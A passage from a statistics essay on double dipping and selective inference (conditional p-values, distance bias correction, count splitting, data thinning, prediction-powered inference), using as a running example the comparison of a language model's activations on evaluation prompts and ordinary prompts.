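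The p-value for the largest of several results can be calculated from a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal curve with one end cut off. Suppose a researcher measures the gap between evaluation and ordinary prompts on several benchmarks, each with its own prompts, and converts each gap to a z-score with a standard deviation of 1. The largest z-score is 2.5. Neufeld and colleagues condition on which benchmark had the largest score and on the second-largest score, l. The largest score then follows a normal distribution cut off below l, because a lower score would not have been the largest. To test whether the true gap on that benchmark is zero, the one-sided p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.5 divided by the probability that it exceeds l.

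| How the researcher chose the benchmark | One-sided p-value | 95 per cent interval for the true z |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.006 | 0.54 to 4.46 |
| Largest score, runner-up at 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.13 to 4.46 |
| Largest score, runner-up at 2.0 | 0.27 | −5.0 to 4.3 |

Little evidence is lost when the winner is clear, but almost none remains when the win is narrow, since a score that must exceed 2.0 will often reach 2.5 by chance.

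The same idea applies to a direction, which a researcher in effect chooses from infinitely many. In *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, Zrnic and Fithian (2022) consider a vector y with normal noise and study its true mean along y's own direction. The difference of means, x̄ − ȳ, is one such y. Once the direction is fixed, only the length of y can vary. If the noise has the same known variance in every dimension and the true gap along ŵ is zero, that length, in standard errors, follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. For d = 4096, this distribution has mean 64 and standard deviation 0.7, so an observed length of 64 standard errors is typical and gives a p-value of about 0.5.

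For n = 100, the conditional 95 per cent interval for the gap along ŵ extends about 0.39σ on either side of its centre. Holding out 50 prompts per group for testing gives an equally wide interval but leaves only 50 per group for estimating the direction, whereas the conditional method uses all 100.

However, this result depends on the noise model. A researcher who underestimates σ by 2 per cent would reject a true null more than half the time in a one-sided 5 per cent test, because the error shifts the observed length by 1.3 and the length's standard deviation is 0.7. Unequal variances cause a worse problem. Zrnic and Fithian show that the conditional distribution then depends on the true difference δ only through ŵ·Σ⁻¹δ, not the gap ŵ·δ. Very different gaps fit the data equally well, so the interval for the gap is infinite unless ŵ is an eigenvector of Σ. Activations have very unequal variances,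 so this method is of little use for the gap along a difference-of-means direction.

### Where conditional methods work, and their wide intervals

Statisticians have worked out the conditional distribution for several other ways of choosing what to test. Neufeld and colleagues list variables selected by the lasso, clusters, regression trees, changepoints and principal components. Clustering is the most relevant to representations, since a researcher might cluster activations and then test whether the clusters differ. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends the method to pipelines that also remove outliers and select features. Its p-value conditions on the detected outliers, the selected features and the cluster labels together. The software accepts different arrangements of these steps without new derivations, but supports only two algorithms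 for each kind of step. The proof assumes normal noise with a known covariance matrix.

Each method requires a selection rule that the researcher can write down. An analyst who looked at several plots and picked an interesting layer has no such rule. Even a formal rule may not fit normal practice. When Neufeld and colleagues applied a conditional method to single-cell data, they had to drop the preprocessing they used with the other methods, and the results were sensitive to the clustering algorithm's random seed.

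Very wide intervals are common when the choice was close, as in the last row of the table. Many conditional methods describe the selection event as a set of linear inequalities on the data. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (2018) proves that intervals built this way after the lasso can have infinite expected length. In the paper's simulations, the condition for this held except in somewhat extreme cases, such as a penalty so large that it excludes almost every variable. Such an interval can still be short most of the time, so the practical problem is an occasional enormous interval. Neufeld and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise at the selection stage, which guarantees that some information remains for the interval.

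### Which samples should the error rate cover?

Statisticians disagree about whether an interval for a chosen parameter needs conditional coverage. A 95 per cent interval has unconditional coverage if it contains the chosen parameter in 95 per cent of all repetitions of the study, and conditional coverage if it does so in 95 per cent of the repetitions that led to the same choice. Conditional coverage is stricter, because it implies unconditional coverage.

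Neufeld and colleagues defend conditional coverage with an example. A government tries several programmes, adopts the one with the best result, and wants to estimate its effect. A Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval to allow for the number of candidates, gives unconditional coverage, but coverage is lowest when the government has picked the wrong programme. In a simulation with one effective programme, their 90 per cent Bonferroni intervals contained the true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when an ineffective programme had won. If the interval misses in such a case, the government is wrong about both which programme to adopt and how well it works. Neufeld and colleagues also note that unconditional coverage does not lead naturally to a p-value for the chosen hypothesis, but accept that conditional coverage can be strict enough to remove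 nearly all power.

Goeman and Solari argue that the researcher controls both the selection and the test, so the error rate should apply to the two together. Any conditional procedure then has an unconditional counterpart that rejects at least as much. Take two independent p-values, and suppose the researcher discards those above 0.5, doubles the rest and applies Hochberg's correction for multiple tests at the 5 per cent level. If both nulls are true, both p-values are discarded in a quarter of samples, so the overall chance of a false rejection is only 3.75 per cent. Applying Hochberg's correction to the two original p-values raises that chance to exactly 5 per cent and rejects everything that the filtered procedure rejects, and sometimes more, so the filter only reduces power in this example.

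Zrnic and Fithian also prefer an unconditional guarantee, partly because it holds under unequal variances. The classical way to get one is Scheffé's method, which gives intervals valid for all directions at once, with a margin that grows with √d. For 100 prompts per group and 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, the interval around the in-sample gap of 9.05σ runs from about −0.2σ to 18.3σ. It correctly includes zero but gives almost no information about the size of the gap. Zrnic and Fithian narrow the interval by covering only the directions that the data could plausibly have produced. This works well when x̄ − ȳ is long compared with its noise, because ŵ would then hardly change in a new sample, but in the running case the noise dominates.

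Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, explain why intervals like Scheffé's are so wide. These intervals are centered on the inflated estimate, so to reach the true value on one side they must extend equally far on the other, where the extra width is unnecessary. In simulations of choosing the largest of several normal variables, conditional intervals were narrower than widened intervals that used the same selection. This held even when the widened intervals had the smallest margin that could work, which requires knowing the true value. The finding is consistent with Goeman and Solari's result, which guarantees that a good unconditional procedure exists but not that the usual ones are good.

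The right guarantee for a representation depends on how the result will be used. A researcher who will deploy the winning direction as a monitor needs to know how well it works given that it was selected, as in the policy example. If the claim is only that the model treats evaluation prompts differently somewhere among its layers, controlling the unconditional error rate is enough, and a permutation test that repeats the search over layers does this.

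### Subtracting the noise from a distance

A researcher may not need a direction at all. The question of how differently a model represents two groups concerns the length of δ, the difference between the population means. On average, the squared length of x̄ − ȳ exceeds that of δ by the noise term 2σ²d/n, or its equivalent when variances differ. Green and colleagues estimate this term from the data and subtract it:

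estimate of ‖δ‖² = Σₖ (β̂ₖ² − V̂(β̂ₖ))

where β̂ₖ is the observed difference between the group averages in dimension k, and V̂(β̂ₖ) is its estimated squared standard error.

In Green and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the average embedding of the word "immigration" is (−0.1, 1.2) for Democrats and (0, 1) for Republicans, so the squared distance is 0.05. If each coordinate of the difference had a standard error of 0.15, the correction would be 2 × 0.0225 = 0.045, leaving 0.005. In the running null example, the squared gap and the correction are both about 82σ², and the corrected estimate averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1.8σ². A true gap of 3σ, which barely changed the in-sample separation, would give a corrected estimate of about 9σ², plus or minus 2σ². The corrected estimate can be negative, which they advise reading as no difference.

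The correction matters most when comparing distances between groups of different sizes. If 1,000 people are divided at random into two groups of 500, the squared standard errors are proportional to 1/500 + 1/500, or 0.004. If they are divided into groups of 900 and 100, the squared standard errors are proportional to 0.011. The unequal groups look about 2.8 times as far apart in squared distance, although neither pair differs. Green and colleagues found this pattern in random groups of Twitter users, using one tweet containing the word "children" from each user. As the sample grew from 200 to 10,000 tweets, the distances shrank but their ratio stayed essentially the same. Because distances between embeddings have no natural unit, researchers often judge one by comparing it with another. Without the correction, the smaller size of a racial minority could lead them to conclude that the minority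 and majority differ more than the two political parties do.

The standard errors must account for related items. In the simulation where every observation appeared twice, ordinary standard errors removed only about half of the bias, while standard errors that clustered each pair of copies removed nearly all of it.

### Intervals for the corrected distance

Bootstrap intervals work poorly for a squared distance. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws new samples from the observed prompts, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic on each. The observed averages already contain noise, and resampling adds the same amount again. In the null example, the observed squared gap is about 82σ², but the bootstrap values average about 163σ². Subtracting the correction twice, as Green and colleagues did, fixes the centre but not the spread. A squared distance varies more when the true distance is large,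 and the bootstrap resamples as if the true gap were the observed 9σ, so under the null its standard deviation is about 1.7 times too large.

In their simulations with 1,000 observations, the bootstrap's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value nearly 100 per cent of the time when the effect was small. They recommend the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with one observation left out at a time. Its coverage was about 98 per cent for small effects and closer to 95 per cent for larger ones. They use a permutation test to test whether the distance is zero.

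### The same correction in neuroimaging

Neuroscientists arrived at an equivalent estimator while measuring distances between the patterns of brain activity that different stimuli produce. Noise inflates those distances too. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that noisier conditions look further apart, so the design of an experiment can create a pattern of distances that is not present in the brain. The paper's remedy is to estimate the difference vector twice, from independent parts of the data, and take the inner product of the two estimates. Because the noise in the two parts is unrelated, its contribution to the product averages zero.

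With more than two parts, the researcher averages the inner products over all pairs of different parts. In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, for example, the parts were separate scanning runs. Green and colleagues call this functionally equivalent to their correction but harder to extend to complex designs. For n matched pairs of prompts, with each pair as its own part, the two methods give identical results. The squared length of the average difference is the average inner product over all pairs of difference vectors, including each vector with itself. Subtracting the squared standard errors removes the products of vectors with themselves and leaves the average over pairs of different vectors.

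Many neuroscientists first rescale the data by the noise covariance, so that noisy or correlated channels count for less. This gives the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or "crossnobis" distance. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther, Nili and colleagues, 2016) compared the reliability of such distances with that of classification accuracy and correlation distance. *Representational models* describes the crossnobis distance as more reliable and easier to interpret than the alternatives, and as unbiased if the noise covariance is correct. Green and colleagues found that rescaling brings the bias back in their setting. They rescaled by the covariance of the pooled data, which includes the difference between the groups, whereas the crossnobis distance uses only the noise covariance.

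The inner products in a cross-validated distance share data, as the folds do in cross-fitting, so treating them as independent would again understate the variance. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) derives the correct means and covariances and uses them for a normal approximation. Like the corrected variance for cross-fitting, this approximation fails under the global null when a few directions dominate. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the distance avoids the approximation.

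## Theory: when the representation itself was fitted to the tested items

The methods so far take each prompt's vector as given and estimate only a direction. Often, though, researchers also learn the coordinates from the tested items. They may compute principal components from the activations of all 2n prompts, or train an autoencoder (a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them) on those activations. In text analysis, they may use the corpus under study to train word vectors or to fit a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of a few typical word distributions. A language model's pretraining text may also contain the test items without the researcher knowing.

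Comparing two labelled groups is usually safe if nobody used the labels to learn the coordinates. But testing whether an input feature, such as a word or a gene, varies along a learned coordinate is not safe, because the coordinate was computed partly from that feature.

### Comparing groups along coordinates learned without labels

Suppose a researcher pools the 2n activation vectors and computes their principal components without using the labels. Under the global null, the labels are exchangeable, meaning every assignment of them is equally likely. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the components, so the labels stay exchangeable in the new coordinates. A permutation test that refits the direction after each shuffle therefore remains exact, even though the researcher computes the components only once.

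An ordinary t-test along the first component also has about the right error rate under the global null, because the component is computed from the tested prompts without their labels. The difference-of-means direction that gave a t of 64 came from the same prompts but used the labels. For the same reason, a researcher can compress the activations of all 2n prompts without the labels, then split the prompts, fit a probe on one half, and validly test the global null by shuffling the labels of the other half.

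The argument requires the fitting procedure to treat all items alike. A historian who trains separate word vectors on each decade's court rulings violates this requirement because the training uses the decade labels, so the vectors must be retrained for every shuffle of those labels. Training an autoencoder on all the evaluation prompts before the ordinary prompts also uses the labels, through the order of training. Randomizing the order prevents this.

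Pretraining is harder to deal with. If both kinds of prompt appeared equally often in a language model's training data, the labels are still exchangeable. If only the evaluation prompts appeared, a permutation test can reject just because the model was trained on them. The researcher can't retrain the model on each shuffle, so the practical choice is to use prompts written after the training data were collected, or a model that wasn't trained on the test prompts.

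Qu (2026), in *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting*, fitted a topic model to 104,400 blood cells from 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus, without using the diagnoses. The model describes each cell as a mixture of 30 gene programs, which are sets of genes that tend to be active together. Qu then shuffled the diagnoses among the donors and tested whether the use of each program differed between the groups. At the 5 per cent level, the tests rejected the null hypothesis 4.3 per cent of the time. Four other models gave 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, and a second cohort of 115 people, most of them with COVID-19, gave 5.3 per cent. Qu concludes that splitting the counts is unnecessary for this kind of comparison.

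Prediction was hardly affected either. The AUROC for lupus was 0.967 when the topic model was fitted to all the donors' cells and 0.964 when Qu refitted it without the test donors. This gap in AUROC could be larger with a hundred prompts in thousands of dimensions, where each prompt has more influence on the components. If the groups differ, their difference also affects the coordinates, and the permutation test gives no interval for the size of the group difference.

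### When the tested feature helped to build the coordinate

A researcher might cluster documents and then test which words distinguish the clusters, or estimate how far each cell has developed and then test which genes change during development. Neither case has an outside label to shuffle, because the clusters and developmental estimates come from the same data used in the tests.

If a clustering algorithm splits 200 draws from a single normal distribution into two clusters, it will cut the data near the middle. The two halves then have means about 1.6σ apart and a standard deviation of about 0.6σ each, which gives a t-statistic of about 19 for a difference that the clustering created. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* gives a similar example with 500 simulated cells and five genes, where every count comes from the same distribution. After the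 cells were clustered into two groups, all five genes had small p-values for a difference between the groups.

Splitting the items does not solve this. Suppose the researcher estimates the first principal component w on half of the cells and uses the other half for testing. Each test cell needs a coordinate along w, and the only way to get one is to project the cell's own data:

coordinate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

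If the researcher tests whether gene j varies with the coordinate, gene j is on both sides of the comparison, because the coordinate includes the term w_j x_j. The running case did not have this problem because it compared a prompt's score with its label, which is not one of the numbers that make up the score.

If the features are independent and have equal variance, the size of the leak for feature j is its correlation with the coordinate, which equals w_j. With ten equally weighted features, this correlation is 0.32, and 100 test items give a t of about 3.3. With 4,096 equally weighted features, it is 1/64, and t would reach 2 only with about 16,000 items. A small study can therefore look sound while a larger one with the same design produces false positives. Real components usually put more weight on some features, and for those features the problem appears with fewer items.

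*Inference after latent variable estimation* simulated 200 cells and ten genes with no real trajectory, and the p-values were still too small after the cells were split. Neufeld and colleagues note in their review that the same problem affects clusters. Scientists still often overlook that assigning cells in the test half to clusters requires those cells' own data.

The researchers behind the simulations considered several other ways out:

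- **Splitting the genes.** They could estimate the coordinate from half of the genes and test the rest. The p-values are valid if the genes are independent, but the two halves of the genes are tested against different coordinates, whereas biologists want one coordinate for all of them.
- **Shuffling one gene and refitting.** The jackstraw, a method that Chung and Storey published in 2015, shuffles a gene's counts across cells and estimates the coordinate again. This is sound but needs a new set of refits for every gene. The faster version pools the shuffled values of many genes, and in the simulation it gave p-values that were too small for some genes and too large for others.
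- **Shuffling after the fit.** PseudotimeDE, a 2021 method by Song and Li, shuffles the finished coordinates across cells. This destroys the built-in association in the shuffled data but leaves it in the real data, so the p-values are too small. Shuffling labels while keeping ŵ fixed fails for the same reason.

Conditional selective inference would need a separate derivation for each way of estimating the coordinate. These derivations usually assume that the data are normally distributed, and gene counts are not.

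### Count splitting

The researchers propose count splitting, which divides the counts instead of the cells or the genes. Suppose a cell has 12 reads of a gene, meaning the sequencer detected 12 molecules from that gene. A fair coin flip assigns each read to a training table or a test table, so perhaps 7 reads go into the training table and 5 into the test table. Repeating this for every gene in every cell gives two complete tables with the same rows and columns. The analysis then has three steps.

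1. Divide each count at random, sending each read to the training table with probability ε.
2. Estimate the hidden variable from the training table. Every cell now has a coordinate.
3. For each gene, test whether its counts in the test table vary with that coordinate.

The two tables come from the same cells, so it may seem surprising that they can be independent. Two effects work against each other. For a given total, more reads in training means fewer in the test table, which pushes the correlation down. But totals vary from one measurement to the next, and a high total puts more reads in both tables, which pushes the correlation up. Together they give

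covariance = ε(1 − ε) × (variance of the count − mean of the count)

A Poisson distribution describes counts of independent random events, such as detected molecules. Its variance equals its mean, so the two effects cancel exactly. The table shows what happens to a count that averages 10 when the researcher uses a fair coin.

| How the count behaves | Variance | Covariance of the two parts | Correlation |
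|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 10 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Poisson | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| More variable than Poisson | 30 | 5 | 0.5 |

For Poisson counts the two parts are fully independent, and no other distribution has this property under coin flips.

The split reduces precision in both steps. A count and its training part have a correlation of √ε, so with ε = 0.5 the training table is a noisy copy of the full one (correlation 0.71), and the variance of each estimated association doubles. The researchers recommend equal halves and found that count splitting works poorly when most counts are near zero. As with sample splitting, the hypothesis depends on the random split, because the test concerns the coordinate estimated from the training reads.

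In simulations with 2,700 cells and 2,000 genes, count splitting kept the type I error rate at its nominal level, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 94.9 to 95.6 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran the workflows recommended in the tutorials for two popular programs, Seurat and Monocle3, on 500 simulated datasets without any structure. Both workflows gave p-values that were far too small. Adding count splitting made the p-values uniform, as they should be when nothing differs.

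They then applied the method to stem cells that develop into heart muscle over 15 days. On 10,000 cells, count splitting and double dipping mostly agreed about which genes change, although double dipping gave smaller p-values. When the researchers double dipped on the test table alone, which holds half the reads, the p-values were no smaller than those from count splitting, so the earlier difference came from using twice the data. On the 2,303 cells collected on day 0, before development began, count splitting gave roughly uniform p-values for 2,500 genes, while double dipping gave many false positives. Double dipping had done little harm where the signal was strong, but the researchers could know this only because they had the day 0 cells to compare.

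### Thinning other kinds of data

Gene counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. If a count follows a negative binomial distribution with mean Λ and variance Λ + Λ²/b, count splitting with equal halves produces two parts whose correlation is 0.05 when Λ/b is 0.1, 0.33 when it is 1 and 0.83 when it is 10. When Λ/b is 10, count splitting is hardly better than double dipping. Most estimates of Λ/b in the heart data were below 1.

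*Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023) fixes this by randomly drawing, for each count, the probability that each of its reads goes to the training table. This makes the division more uneven, which adds negative correlation that cancels the excess positive correlation. The amount of randomness depends on b, so the researcher has to know b.

Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, extend the idea to any family of distributions in which the sum of two independent members is again a member. Besides the Poisson and negative binomial, this includes the normal, gamma and binomial distributions. For a normal observation x with known variance σ², and equal halves, the researcher draws a number z from N(0, σ²) and forms

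x₁ = (x + z)/2 and x₂ = (x − z)/2

The parts sum to x, and each is normal with half the mean and half the variance of x. Their covariance is (Var(x) − Var(z))/4, which is zero because the researcher gave z the same variance as x. If the researcher gives z the wrong variance σ̃², the covariance is (σ² − σ̃²)/4, so the parts are positively correlated when σ̃² is too small and negatively correlated when it is too large.

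When items are independent and identically distributed, thinning with share ε leaves exactly as much information for training and testing as putting a share ε of the items in the training set. Thinning works better when a few items contain most of the information, because a random split may put all of them in the same set. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that ordinary sample splitting is a special case of thinning.

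Some observations, such as a single yes-or-no outcome, cannot be split into independent parts. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) allows the two parts to be dependent as long as the researcher knows the distribution of one given the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, the researcher reverses each answer with probability 0.2, uses the altered answers to choose a hypothesis, and tests it on the true answers, accounting for what the altered ones reveal. If yes and no are equally common, an altered "yes" means that the true answer is "yes" with probability 0.8. Among items whose altered answer is "yes", the test must therefore compare the share of true "yes" answers with 0.8, not 0.5. Standard software does not make this adjustment, and the calculation can be hard in larger models.

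### An encoder that reads the tested counts

Many recent topic models contain an encoder, a neural network that reads a cell's counts and returns its mixture of programs. Qu used the lupus cells to test whether count splitting works with these models. In each run, Qu shuffled the counts of 300 real genes across cells of the same donor and cell type, so that these genes could have no true association with any program.

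For the main model, reusing all the counts gave a rejection rate of 36.0 per cent among the shuffled genes at the 5 per cent level. Qu then fitted the model to half of the counts and tested on the other half, and the rate was 37.9 per cent. The split did not lower the rate because Qu had also run the encoder on the test half to get each cell's mixture, so the tested gene's own count was again on both sides of the comparison.

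Qu's remedy splits the counts into three parts. It fits the model on the first, passes the second through the fitted encoder to get each cell's mixture, and uses the third for the tests.

| Model | All counts reused | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural topic model | 36.0% | 37.9% | 7.7% |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 25.1% | 17.3% | 5.7% |
| LDVAE | 59.3% | 55.6% | 7.3% |
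| scETM | 50.5% | 57.1% | 7.0% |

These results are evidence against one way of using two parts. The procedure in *Inference after latent variable estimation* is different because it takes each cell's coordinate from the training counts. If Qu had likewise run the encoder on the fitting half, the mixtures would have been independent of the test half under the same assumptions. A third part is useful for computing mixtures from counts that the encoder was not trained on, but it leaves only a third of the data for each task.

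The three-part rates are still above 5 per cent. Qu estimated the parameter b for each gene from all the counts, so the parts may not be quite independent. The test itself also rejected 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of the time when Qu shuffled the mixtures. Qu describes the result as a large reduction, not exact calibration.

The problem had not shown up in Qu's simulation, where the two-part split rejected close to 5 per cent of true nulls for Poisson data with 3,000 cells. Qu attributes the contrast to a lack of power to detect the leak. This is consistent with the arithmetic for principal components, where one feature's contribution to the coordinate may be detectable only with many thousands of items.

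### The noise must be known

With thinning, the difficulty lies in the noise model rather than the test. In *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) argue that the method is circular for clustered data, because it needs the variance of z within a cluster, but the researcher does not know the clusters yet and can only compute the variance of all the data together.

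Suppose two equally common clusters each have a variance of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, so the overall variance is 5. If a researcher uses noise with variance 5 to split the data into two parts, the parts have a correlation of −0.67 within each cluster. If the clustering algorithm then wrongly cuts one true cluster in two, the pieces will also differ in the test part, with the sign reversed, and the test will give a false positive. Hivert and colleagues confirmed in simulations that false positives rise in this way. They also found that power fell when the algorithm identified the clusters almost perfectly. The correlation problem does not arise with Poisson counts, which have no separate variance to estimate.

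Neufeld and colleagues tried several methods on blood cells whose types were known from a separate laboratory measurement. They clustered 1,000 cells of a single type and tested 1,000 genes. Poisson and negative binomial thinning gave p-values closer to uniform than double dipping did, but still too small. Fission did slightly better. Either the distributional assumptions were wrong or the cells were less alike than intended, and small changes in how the cells and genes were chosen changed the results greatly. In a mixture of two cell types, where the signal was strong, double dipping found 800 genes with p below 0.01, the two thinning methods found 714 and 693, and fission found 644.

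According to *Thinning a Wishart Random Matrix* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025), a researcher who does not know the covariance matrix of normal data can still thin two or more vectors that share one distribution, but not a single vector with more than one dimension. This helps little when each item has its own position along a hidden variable, and therefore its own mean.

Survey statistics is one field where the noise variance is known, because government agencies publish an estimate for each district together with its sampling variance, which they calculate from the survey design. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, use these variances to split each district's estimate into a training part and a test part. They stress that the parts are independent only over repeated surveys. For any one published estimate, the two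 parts add up to a fixed number, so they are perfectly negatively correlated.

### Activations have no such noise

This last point rules out thinning for most activations. A network with fixed weights returns the same vector x each time it runs on the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences, so x has no measurement noise to divide. A researcher can still draw random numbers z and form (x + z)/2 and (x − z)/2, but for a fixed prompt the two parts are perfectly negatively correlated, so they are never independent.

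The researcher could instead treat the variation between prompts as the noise. That would require estimating the covariance matrix of thousands of dimensions from a few hundred prompts, and the activations would have to be close to normally distributed. It would also count as noise the differences between prompts that a cluster or principal component is meant to describe, which is the problem Hivert and colleagues found.

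Exceptions arise when the data contain real randomness. If a representation averages the activations over several sampled answers to each prompt, the researcher can learn the coordinates from some of the answers and test on the others. Word counts in documents can also be thinned, although they vary more than Poisson counts would because words tend to come in bursts.

In most other cases, the solution is to learn the representation from separate data. An autoencoder, like principal components, needs no labels, so a researcher can train it on thousands of prompts that are not used in the test. For text embeddings, a researcher can use an existing model that was not trained on the corpus. Either approach is enough for comparing labelled groups, and gives a fixed coordinate for confidence intervals as well as tests.

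Fitting the representation on separate items is not enough to test whether an input feature varies along the coordinate, because a new item's coordinate is still computed from that feature. To test whether the word "visa" goes with a learned topic, a researcher could compute each document's coordinate from its first half and count the word in the second half. There is usually no sensible test for a single dimension of the activations. If the coordinate is a weighted sum that includes that dimension, the two are related by definition, and the weight already describes how.

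## Simulations: measured error rates and coverage

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true values, generates many datasets and counts how often a method gets the answer wrong. This count has sampling error. If a method's true coverage is 90 per cent, its measured coverage over 200 datasets can easily fall anywhere from 86 to 94 per cent. With 2,000 datasets, the range narrows to about 89 to 91 per cent.

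### Choosing a winner, a region or a cluster

Neufeld and colleagues simulated three ways of using the data to choose the question. For each, they computed an ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval, as if they had chosen the question before seeing the data.

- **Winner.** Each of 100 candidates gets one normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1, and the interval is for the true value of the candidate with the highest score. Reporting the best of 100 combinations of layer and token position is a similar exercise.
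- **Region.** A regression tree divides observations into groups by yes-or-no questions about their variables. Here it makes one cut through 200 observations with 20 variables, and the interval is for the mean outcome on the side with the higher average.
- **Cluster.** The k-means algorithm sorts 200 observations of 20 features into two clusters, and the interval is for the difference between the clusters in the first feature.

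The table gives the percentage of 2,000 datasets in which the interval contained the true value.

| What the data chose | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.85 | 77.9 | 88.8 |
| Region | 35.8 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| Cluster | 37.0 | 85.8 | 90.6 |

The first figure can be checked by calculation. With no signal, every true value is zero, so the interval contains the true value only if the highest of the 100 scores is below 1.64, which happens in about 0.6 per cent of datasets. The cluster figure is less extreme because the interval concerns only one of the 20 features, and the separation that k-means creates is spread over all of them. Along the line joining the two cluster centres, coverage would be close to zero.

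The averages in the medium column can hide a complete failure of coverage in some datasets. In the example of choosing among programmes, the effective programme had a true value of 4 and the others had zero. The ordinary intervals covered the winner's true value 85 per cent of the time. When the effective programme won, coverage was 94 per cent, slightly above nominal because the programme would have lost if its score had been unusually low. When another programme won, which these figures imply happened in about 9 per cent of datasets, the ordinary interval never contained the true value, while the Bonferroni interval contained it 81 per cent of the time. The researcher can't tell from the data whether the effective programme won.

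Tests fail in the same way as intervals. In the simulations of *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), an ordinary test for a difference between estimated clusters rejected a true null in 85 to 100 per cent of datasets. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) reports false rejection rates of 82 to 100 per cent for a test of whether two forecasting methods are equally accurate within each cluster of data series. The rate rose as the series got longer. The paper's split-sample test estimates the clusters from the first 20 per cent of the time periods, skips a few periods and tests on the rest. Splitting works here, unlike with cells, because each series appears in both parts and keeps its cluster label.

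### What the valid methods cost

Neufeld and colleagues then compared five methods on a two-level regression tree. They generated 200 observations with 20 variables and a noise standard deviation of 2.5. The true model had four groups with means of 0, β, β and 2β, where β was 1, 2 or 5. They ran 1,000 datasets for each value of β and measured coverage, interval length, and how closely the estimated groups matched the true ones.

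The ordinary intervals reached 90 per cent coverage only at β = 5. The other four methods reached it at every signal strength, but with different drawbacks.

Sample splitting builds the tree on some observations and computes intervals from the rest. Its intervals do not get shorter as the signal gets stronger, because it discards any information in the tree-building observations that was not needed to build the tree. It can also give an infinite interval when a group has no observations left for testing. With 90 per cent of the observations used to build the tree, only 20 remain. The smallest true group contains about 8 per cent of the population, so it would receive none of the 20 in roughly a fifth of datasets.

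Data thinning splits each outcome into two noisy parts, so every group has test data and every interval is finite. It found the true groups about as well as sample splitting did.

Full conditional selective inference built the tree on all the data, so it had the best groups. Its intervals were often extremely wide when the signal was weak, but as the signal grew, its median interval became shorter than those of splitting and thinning.

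The randomised version of conditional inference adds noise to the choice of cuts and then conditions on the resulting tree. For the same quality of grouping, it gave shorter intervals than splitting or thinning, and it avoided extremely long intervals.

Neufeld and colleagues gave every method the true noise variance. This somewhat favours thinning and both conditional methods, because their guarantees require the true variance, while sample splitting works just as well with an estimate.

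### Predictions that stand in for labels

Double dipping also affects studies that use a model's predictions in place of missing labels. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 45,000 prompts are safety evaluations, has hand labels for 1,000 of them and uses a probe to guess the rest. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources:

estimate = (average prediction on the unlabelled prompts) + (average of label minus prediction on the labelled prompts)

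The second term corrects for the probe's errors, so the estimate is valid even if the probe is poor. But if the researcher trained the probe on the same 1,000 labels, its errors are smaller on them than elsewhere. The correction is then too small, and so is the standard error, which depends on the spread of those errors.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, used real data to measure the damage done by training the prediction model on the study's own labelled data. Their dataset has housing prices, incomes, night-time light and road length for 46,418 locations, so they could compute the true regression coefficients from the full set. In each of 200 runs, they treated 1,000 locations as labelled and the rest of the study sample as unlabelled. They predicted prices with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and trained it on a separate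 labelled set of 23,000, 4,600 or 1,000 locations. In the overlapping version, they also trained it on the study's 1,000 labelled locations.

The table shows the percentage coverage of 90 per cent intervals for PPI++, a variant that gives less weight to predictions when they are poor.

| Coefficient | Overlap, 23,000 separate | Overlap, 4,600 separate | Overlap, 1,000 separate | Held out, range over the three sizes |
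|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 91.5 | 72.5 | 47.0 | 88.0–92.5 |
| Income | 91.5 | 83.0 | 51.0 | 89.0–93.5 |
| Night-time light | 92.0 | 70.0 | 54.0 | 88.5–91.5 |
| Road length | 93.0 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 91.5–95.0 |

The reused locations made up 4 per cent of the training data in the first column, 18 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. The total amount of training data also fell, so the design can't separate the effect of a larger overlap from that of a smaller training set.

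With 1,000 separate locations, overlap made the intervals about a third as wide as those from the labelled data alone. If the estimate of the intercept varied as much as the ordinary one, an interval that narrow would contain the true value about 42 per cent of the time, close to the 47 per cent that Song and colleagues observed. The intervals for road length were just as narrow but had roughly the right coverage, so the estimates of that coefficient must have been unusually close to the true value. A researcher with a single dataset could not tell which coefficient's intervals had the right coverage.

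The weighting in PPI++ did not correct for overlap. With overlap, its intervals were practically identical to those of the basic method, presumably because predictions look very accurate on labels the model has already seen, so the weight stays high. On held-out data, PPI++ shortened the intercept's interval by only 6 or 7 per cent, so an interval two-thirds shorter should have made a researcher suspicious.

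When there is no separate labelled set, cross-fitting can supply predictions for the study's own data. In another experiment with 500 runs, Song and colleagues found that five-fold cross-fitting gave intervals at least as wide as the ordinary ones when the model used only the three original variables. Adding a simulated variable that strongly predicted price made the intervals much shorter.

### When reuse makes two groups look alike

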